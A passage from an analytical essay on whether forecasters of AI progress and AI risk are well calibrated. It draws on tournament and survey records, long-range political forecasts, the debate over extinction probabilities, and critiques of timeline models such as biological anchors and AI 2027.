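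Prieto attributes the largest shortfalls on the computing forecasts to a spike in the price of graphics chips, probably due to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. But good forecasters make their ranges wide enough to allow for unusual events, and these ranges were often too narrow. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, results should fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

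### What the tournament's forecasters expected by 2025

The 2022 persuasion tournament also included 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test that uses long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
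|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad question is the closest thing in these records to an AI timeline, because forecasters had to estimate the year in which AI would win gold. Both groups gave less than a 10% chance to a win by July 2025, so the win came before their 80% ranges began. A probability this low could come from a central estimate that was too late or an early tail that was too thin, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

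For MATH we can partly separate the two. Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median forecast for the 2024 score, about 80%, but the experts put their 95th percentile at 95% and he put his at 97.5%. A year later, with more evidence, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. Both had meant that chance to be 5%. Steinhardt attributes his advantage to practice, since most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

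In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, when AI had either just reached 50% or was about to. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time before the new result came out. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, but in 2023 Metaculus still gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed their new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would.

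The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their errors on AI therefore don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk, so the record doesn't favour either side in the argument about extinction. A simple extrapolation of current trends was more accurate than the individual forecasters over the 38 questions.

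### A direct count of 80% ranges

So far, the evidence about the width of forecasts has mostly been how far into the tail a result fell. A survey by the website AI Digest provides hit rates, meaning how often the result fell inside a forecaster's range. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year, and between 111 and 149 of them gave a usable 80% range on each of seven questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

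| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
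| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The average hit rate is 81% for the five benchmarks and 77% for all seven questions. Both rates are far higher than the laboratory studies would suggest, and higher than Carlini's readers could have achieved on his example question. They are the best evidence that people can give ranges of about the right width for AI progress. People may have done well because the survey told them the current scores, which gave them a firm starting point.

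This is a limited test, however. Only a minority of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. The forecasts covered a single year. Most respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast, and half predicted high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who did were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. After publishing, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3%, and the hit rate may be based on the older figure.

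Revenue is the clearest failure, and both faults contributed. The median forecast was too low by almost half, and more than two in five ranges didn't extend far enough to include the actual figure. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have been too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

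People also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much.

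### Forecasts for 2026

Later forecasts of coding ability have mostly been too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

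The central forecast was clearly too low, but the miss is less significant than it looks. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a lucky run can raise the top score a lot, which is a reason to give a wide range. The published medians don't show whether the experts gave one.

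The panel's next forecast has not yet resolved. It concerns an AI system's time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, and the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median and was more than four fifths of the way from the earlier record to the experts' median. The final figure can only be the same or higher. The speed of the gain suggests that the experts' median was too low, although an outcome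 above the median wouldn't be much of a surprise in itself, since it should happen half the time.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey and made the same kind of error a few months earlier. In January 2026 the longest horizon at 50% success was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. She also thought for a while that AI had overturned her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She found that case more ambiguous on closer inspection in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of ten such predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

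### AI 2027 and the opposite error

*AI 2027* is the main example of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario against events, it found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later raised that estimate to about 75%. An event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years and one month at 65% of the predicted pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

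Some of the gap comes from the project's starting estimate. One measure it graded was uplift, or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The project published the scenario before METR released a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It now thinks its uplift estimate for early 2025 was too high and that uplift reached that level only in late 2025. Forecasters who start too high will seem to have predicted too much progress even if they get the rate of change right, so the project says the grading was arguably too harsh.

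A scenario also describes a single path, not a range. The ranges were in a companion document, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Lifland's 80% range there for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers ran from 2026 to some time after 2050, with a median of 2030. The slower pace therefore counts against the scenario's central story, but a delay of a year or so is well within Lifland's range and gives no reason to think it was too narrow.

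### How many tests is this?

In most of the large misses on benchmarks, forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Benchmarks are the part of AI where progress has most often outpaced forecasts, and HLMI includes many tasks that no benchmark covers, so these misses don't necessarily mean that all AI dates should move earlier. Epoch AI's respondents had better data on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the world, and their forecasts of those effects were worse. They expected much less revenue and much more public concern than there turned out to be.

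The misses also overlap, because MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and the same few language models raised the scores on both benchmarks. If forecasters in 2021 or 2022 underestimated what larger language models could do, that one mistake would have made their forecasts too low on all of these questions.

If the tournament's four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If the outcomes were instead as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. Assuming independence, both groups were badly overconfident. Assuming the strongest correlation, the superforecasters still look overconfident, but the experts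 may just have been unlucky.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how little the extra questions add. If every pair of *n* questions has errors with correlation *r*, their average is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred only 1.98. The 0.5 is invented, but even at 0.2, twenty questions are worth only about four. Two independent questions would not usually be enough to tell a calibrated forecaster from a badly overprecise one, though twenty usually would be.

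Questions about different things in different years will therefore help more than additional questions about next year's benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who gets them right. The persuasion tournament will provide a longer-term test when its next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

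## Long-range questions without feedback

Weather forecasters get unusually good practice at calibration. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain will know within a day whether it rained, and nobody will dispute the answer. She makes a new forecast every day, so after a year or two she has a long record to check and learn from.

Forecasters of human-level AI get almost no practice with feedback. They may have to wait decades for an event that can happen only once. They may also disagree about whether it has happened, because AI systems are much better at some things than others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%. Extinction is less ambiguous, but forecasters can only ever learn that it hasn't happened yet.

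The early part of a date range can be tested as the years pass, but only slowly. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 people, mostly AI researchers, in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2022 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. No such machine existed by then. Someone who said 10% had given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who said 1% had given it a 99% chance, so ten years of evidence favoured the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

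### Political forecasts 25 years ahead

Researchers have rarely collected probabilities for events decades away and then checked them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did so in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scoring forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that secession, war or negotiation would change various borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly but do change, and left out very unlikely events such as Iceland building a nuclear bomb. Over 25 years, the event in question happened for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

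Nuclear weapons specialists did better on the nuclear questions than the well-educated generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the generalists on the border questions (0.097 against 0.092).

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods on both topics. The nuclear experts' Brier score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, and error grew 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. But part of this decline comes from the Brier score, which tends to get worse as rare events become more common. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions resolved yes within five years, and five did within 25. Someone who knew those rates in advance and gave every country the same probability would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25. The experts scored about the same at five years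 and about half that at 25, so their advantage over this baseline grew with the length of the forecast.

They also seem to have been fairly well calibrated. The calibration part of the Brier score was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, which corresponds to a gap of about five percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. But 65% of all answers were 0%, and the figure combines the three horizons, which makes the result less impressive. Forecasts that an event was more likely than not are a harder test. These had to be at least 60%, because the answer scale went up in tenths. When nuclear experts made such forecasts, the event happened 77% of the time, compared with only 55% for generalists on the nuclear questions. Since 55% is below the lowest probability they could have given, the generalists were overconfident.

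Forecasters also raised their estimates too slowly as the period lengthened. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range estimates than this calculation implies. The same tendency could affect risk estimates that run to 2100.

The study is too small to be strong evidence. All the nuclear successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate even though the same country can appear six times. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well, and that people spent only about a minute on each country. Still, the study is evidence against the view that 25-year probabilities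 are worthless. It is much weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because someone judging Pakistan in 1988 could look at the countries that had already built a bomb, and there is no comparable list for human-level AI.

### Older predictions

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many are too vague to judge, and the data needed to check the precise ones can be hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with.

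A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, only 3% or 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But it came without a range, so we can't tell whether the forecaster would have given an overprecise one, such as 6.3 to 6.4 billion, or one that included the actual figure, such as 6 to 6.7 billion. Muehlhauser's review therefore doesn't show whether long-range forecasters have been overconfident, only that hardly anyone recorded the information needed to check.

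Predictions about AI have the same gaps. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It reported that expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. As AI Impacts noted, their public dataset doesn't even divide people into experts and non-experts. The claim has outlived the correction, though. Sarma and colleagues repeated it in 2026 as evidence about calibration. (They say that language models did most of the drafting and that human researchers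 checked the facts.)

The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it sounds. AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and predictions of later dates couldn't be judged yet. The same problem affects a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in the early 1970s. According to Müller and Bostrom, 17% put adult-level machine intelligence 20 years away and 19% put it 50 years away, and both dates passed without it. Another 25% said more than 50 years, but we don't know how sure any of them were.

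The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years away need not be a mistake, and neither need a median that slips by a year every year. Disagreement between experts is better evidence of error. If their dates are scattered over decades, most of them must be wrong by many years whatever the true date is, and any expert who gave a range a few years wide would probably have been overprecise. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a review by AI Impacts, concludes that such predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. It finds a probable bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and to get their predictions published.

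### Does short-range calibration carry over?

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave ranges of about the right width for benchmark scores a year ahead, but similar people's ranges for 2050 could still be unreliable. A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a measure of progress rises each year by a fixed amount plus random variation, and nobody knows the fixed amount exactly. The random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points a year, and the forecaster's error about the fixed amount has a standard deviation of 1 point.

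Over one year, the error in estimating the fixed amount hardly matters, and the total standard deviation is √(9 + 1), or 3.2 points. Over 25 years, the random variation partly cancels out and grows only to 15 points. But the estimation error repeats every year and grows to 25 points, so the total is √(225 + 625), or 29 points.

Now suppose a forecaster has answered hundreds of one-year questions about different measures and has learned that her errors have a standard deviation of 3.2. If she assumes that each year's error is independent of the last, she will expect a standard deviation of 3.2 × √25, or 16, over 25 years. Her 80% ranges will contain the outcome 80% of the time at one year but 51% of the time at 25 years, and she could not have learned this from her short-range record.

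The political forecasts are the closest thing to direct evidence, and their results are mixed. The nuclear experts were slightly more accurate than the generalists at five years and were still more accurate at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters who do well early lose accuracy more slowly. But that evidence comes from one topic, and expertise in border disputes didn't improve accuracy over any time range.

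Sarma and colleagues add that no results show whether knowledge of AI or of forecasting matters more for long-range AGI forecasts, so nobody knows whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight. Only a few teams build models of AI timelines, whereas weather forecasting has competing research groups and decades of refinement behind it. Even a forecast that comes true may not demonstrate foresight. The semiconductor industry planned around Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a regular pace, and this helped make it true.

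### Small probabilities need large samples

Risk estimates are even harder to check, because most of them are small. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,200 independent events. If she is calibrated, about 12 will happen, give or take 3 or 4. If we conclude that her estimates are too low only when about 18 or more happen, we will wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster about one time in 20. If the true rate is 2%, about 24 will happen, and the count will reach 18 about 90% of the time. So it takes about 1,200 resolved questions to reliably distinguish a true rate of 2% from a stated 1%.

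The same calculation gives these numbers for other forecasters whose probabilities are half what they should be:

| Stated probability | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 41 |
| 10% | 20% | 101 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,200 |
| 0.38% | 0.76% | about 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 12,000 |

The 0.38% row uses the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100. A single surprise tends to affect many questions about AI at once, so the real numbers would be larger.

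The 1997 forecasters' estimates for nuclear war show how little we can learn from one outcome. On average, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out in the first ten years. Tetlock and colleagues note that we will never know whether the risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or the risk was a billion times smaller. Luck is plausible, since at 5% a year there was a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a war.

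### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard such estimates. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do. She can derive it from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts. Or she can point to her track record.

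They argue that none of these works for AI-caused extinction. Nothing like it has happened before, and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters' track records don't help either, because they come from very different kinds of questions. An excellent election forecaster, for example, couldn't convince anyone that aliens would land within a year.

Their conclusion also depends on the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies or academics using the same forecasts.

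Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They say that scoring forecasts could never show this bias. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million questions to show that the first is better using the log score, and a trillion using the Brier score.

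But those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough with either score. About 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such questions would need only about 1,000. Gross exaggeration would show up with fewer questions. If a calibrated forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens.

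Researchers could therefore detect inflated small probabilities in principle, but nobody has a thousand independent, resolved questions about AI disasters, and a record from other subjects would be open to the objection about aliens.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers are still making forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also argues that probabilities are clearer than words such as "negligible", which people interpret very differently.

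Stating beliefs as numbers also exposes contradictions, as one of her own examples happens to show. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers can't all be right. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000.

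This is a good defence of writing probabilities down, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated. In the best reply to the policy argument, a reader commented on the essay that if the estimates are unreliable, the risk could be higher than forecasters say as well as lower, so policies should also hold up if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they say that those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. But someone who thinks the burden of proof falls on companies building a possibly dangerous technology could start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown any forecaster to be calibrated about extinction, but that is a reason to distrust estimates of 0.01% as well as 10%.

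Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, as well as how probable it is. He compares the problem to rolling a six-sided die when you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and a natural guess is 1/3. In the same way, an expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides or be guessing with almost none, and a policymaker would want to know which. Asking about the evidence wouldn't make calibration any easier to check, however.

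### Substitutes for outcomes

Researchers who can't score forecasts of the event itself most often score forecasts of intermediate milestones instead, such as next year's benchmark results. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of this because a good record on some milestones is evidence of accuracy on others. But these scores don't test a forecaster's view of how likely the milestone is to lead to the event. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that AI will do most software engineering by 2030. If it does, one sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other a 0.1% chance. They will get the same score in 2030, although their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 100.

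Milestones are an imperfect guide to dates. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but they thought it meant little for policy because the question depended on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A bad forecasting record may be more useful than a good one. Hickman suggests that if AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have less reason to believe her claim that AI is all hype.

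Another substitute, used in the persuasion tournament, is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it relies on extra effort bringing people closer to the truth, and on there being no easier way to predict others' answers. Neither assumption is safe for extinction, because there is little evidence for extra effort to uncover, and forecasters can now base their guesses on the tournament's published medians. If all the experts in a future tournament converged on 3% without learning anything about AI, and predicted that the others would say 3% too, they would get perfect scores whether the true risk was 0.01% or 30%.

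LEAP's questions about what its own panellists will later agree on test whether forecasters can predict the panel's opinion. That opinion could change because members leave or start using a term differently. Suppose most panellists agree in 2040 that AGI has existed since 2035. Someone who had predicted agreement in 2040 would be right about the panel, even if she had also expected AGI itself to arrive in 2040. Each of these long-range questions still produces only one result, which may come later than the event.

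## Uncertain inputs and uncertain structure in timeline models

Some forecasters respond to the lack of feedback by turning their reasoning into a model. They estimate quantities that are easier to think about than the date of human-level AI, such as how fast computing power is growing, and a computer calculates which dates follow. The resulting range of dates reflects how unsure they are about those quantities, but usually not how unsure anyone should be about the model itself.

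### From inputs to a range of dates

The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose the date of an AI milestone depends on how capable AI is today, how quickly its capability doubles, and how much capability the milestone requires. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, such as an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 2.5 and 9 months. The computer draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. If 10% of the simulated dates fall before 2028 and 10% fall after 2045, the model's 80% range is 2028 to 2045.

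This range covers uncertainty about the values of the inputs (parameter uncertainty), but not about whether the model's form is right (structural uncertainty). For example, if the equation makes capability double at a steady pace, none of the simulated futures will include a slowdown. Running a million simulations instead of a thousand makes the percentiles smoother but doesn't widen the range.

When several models could be right, the total variance of the date is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means. If *T* is the date and *M* is the model, then Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *M*)] + Var(E[*T* | *M*]).

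For example, suppose two models are equally likely to be right. One gives a bell curve centred on 2030 and the other a bell curve centred on 2040, both with a standard deviation of 3 years. The variance within each model is 9. Each mean is 5 years from the combined mean of 2035, so the variance between the models is 25. The total variance is 34, and almost three quarters of it is structural.

Someone who used only the 2030 model would give an 80% range from early 2026 to late 2033, which would contain the true date only 41% of the time. An 80% range that allowed for both models would run from mid-2027 to mid-2042.

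If a model allows that the milestone may never arrive, the variance of the date is infinite. But the formula still works for whether it arrives by a given year. In the example, the two models give 95% and 5% for arrival by 2035, so the average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. About 0.05 of that is within the models and 0.20 is between them.

### Biological anchors

Modellers can include some structural uncertainty in a forecast's range by weighting several hypotheses. Cotra did this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors". The report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

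The model compares how much computation the training would require with how much will be attainable in each future year, given better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets. The probability for a year is the chance that the required computation will be attainable by then.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used several hypotheses based on biology. Training might take about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, at the low end, or as much as all the brains in evolutionary history performed, at the high end. Other hypotheses start from the size of the brain and estimate how much computation a comparable artificial network would need in order to learn. Cotra weighted and combined the hypotheses, so the model's range reflects the disagreement between them.

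The range is therefore wide, with an 8% chance by 2030 and a 22% chance that the computation will still be out of reach in 2100. But the weighted hypotheses concern only the requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried replacing some of the other inputs with forecasts from the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, and Hadshar reports the results:

| Source of the other inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
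|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters | 3% | 20% | 61% |

The median moves from the early 2050s to the 2080s, even though the distribution for the requirement stays the same. So not all the problems with timeline models are structural. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which used a similar method but also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, originally gave a date of about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

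Cotra also thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could hold things up even if the computation was affordable. She thought it underestimated the chance for dates around 2075, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then. Making both corrections would move the early end of the range later and the late end earlier, so considering a model's structure can narrow a forecast instead of widening it.

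### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 models start from trends in what AI can do rather than from the brain. They forecast when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

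Both started the horizon at 15 minutes, with a typical first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model therefore included some structural uncertainty, but only between a few curves.

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, worked through the code and pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after a fixed time. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take (*T*₀/α)(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ). This total never exceeds *T*₀/α, however large *n* is. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the limit is 45 months, so the curve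 reaches any threshold, even a trillion years of work, in less than four years.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although its median moved to 2035, presumably because the other curves were now far from the threshold. The formula shows how much depends on the 10%. These are the months it takes to reach ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, leaving out the extra speed-up the model adds for AI's help with research:

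| Each doubling is shorter by | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 234 |
| 5% | 51 | 84 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

With the 10% curve, starting with AI that is 60 billion times less capable costs only eight months. Changing 10% to 5% costs fourteen. Yet the original simulation used exactly 10% in every superexponential run and exactly 15 minutes in every run of any kind, so its range didn't reflect any doubt about either number. (Lifland's update soon afterwards gave the percentage a distribution.)

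The team's preferred, more complicated model had a similar problem. One step predicted when AI would score 1.5 on the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. The team assumed that the curve would level off at 2.0, tried other ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, and reported that the choice made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5. As titotal points out, with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the target. A result can look robust when the tests leave out the only values that would change it.

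Titotal also found that the simulation never used this curve. The fitted 80% range for the RE-Bench date ran from early 2026 to early 2027, but the forecasters entered their own ranges. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. This is a fair complaint about presentation, since readers would assume that the simulation used the fit. But Lifland's judgement gave a much wider range than the fit did, which counts in his favour on the question of overconfidence.

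### Many curves fit the same points

METR's trend had only 11 data points at the time. To show how little they settle, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, at least if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some points. These are the dates when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
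| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorses none of these curves and doesn't consider them equally likely. The two earliest dates have also passed or nearly passed. But the table shows what a Monte Carlo range leaves out when it uses only one or two of the curves. The gently accelerating curve and a refitted superexponential curve each have three adjustable numbers and fit the data about equally well, yet by 2030 the gently accelerating curve gives a horizon of a few months and the superexponential curve gives an infinite one.

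More data has not removed the problem. The main finding of a later statistical analysis is its title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In the discussion below it, one participant adds that estimates of the 80% horizon, which the AI 2027 models extend, depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

### The authors' reply and their new model

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges several mistakes but rejects the critique's overall verdict. Correcting one bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research moved the median nine months later. All the corrections together moved the simpler model's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

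The team still defends the superexponential curve and thinks it should have had more weight than the 45% it originally got. METR measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. The team also argues that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

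These arguments make it plausible that the trend eventually bends upwards, but they don't show that the bend has already begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter. The original write-up also gave a reason to doubt the argument about infinity, which is that METR measures an AI's absolute success rate, not whether it beats people, and that rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. More precise inputs won't resolve this disagreement because it is about the model's form. The team says it agrees with titotal that one can draw many different lines through the data.

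In December 2025 the team published a new model. It still extends METR's trend, but also represents limits on computing power and staff, the computation that experiments need, and how good AI is at choosing which experiments to run. With typical inputs from Lifland, the superhuman coder now arrives in December 2031. The old model's superexponential version had put it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

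| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of various inputs, mostly about the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computation that experiments need | 1 year |

The second and fourth rows account for about three of the five years. They are mostly changes to the model's form, including the bug. The team says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

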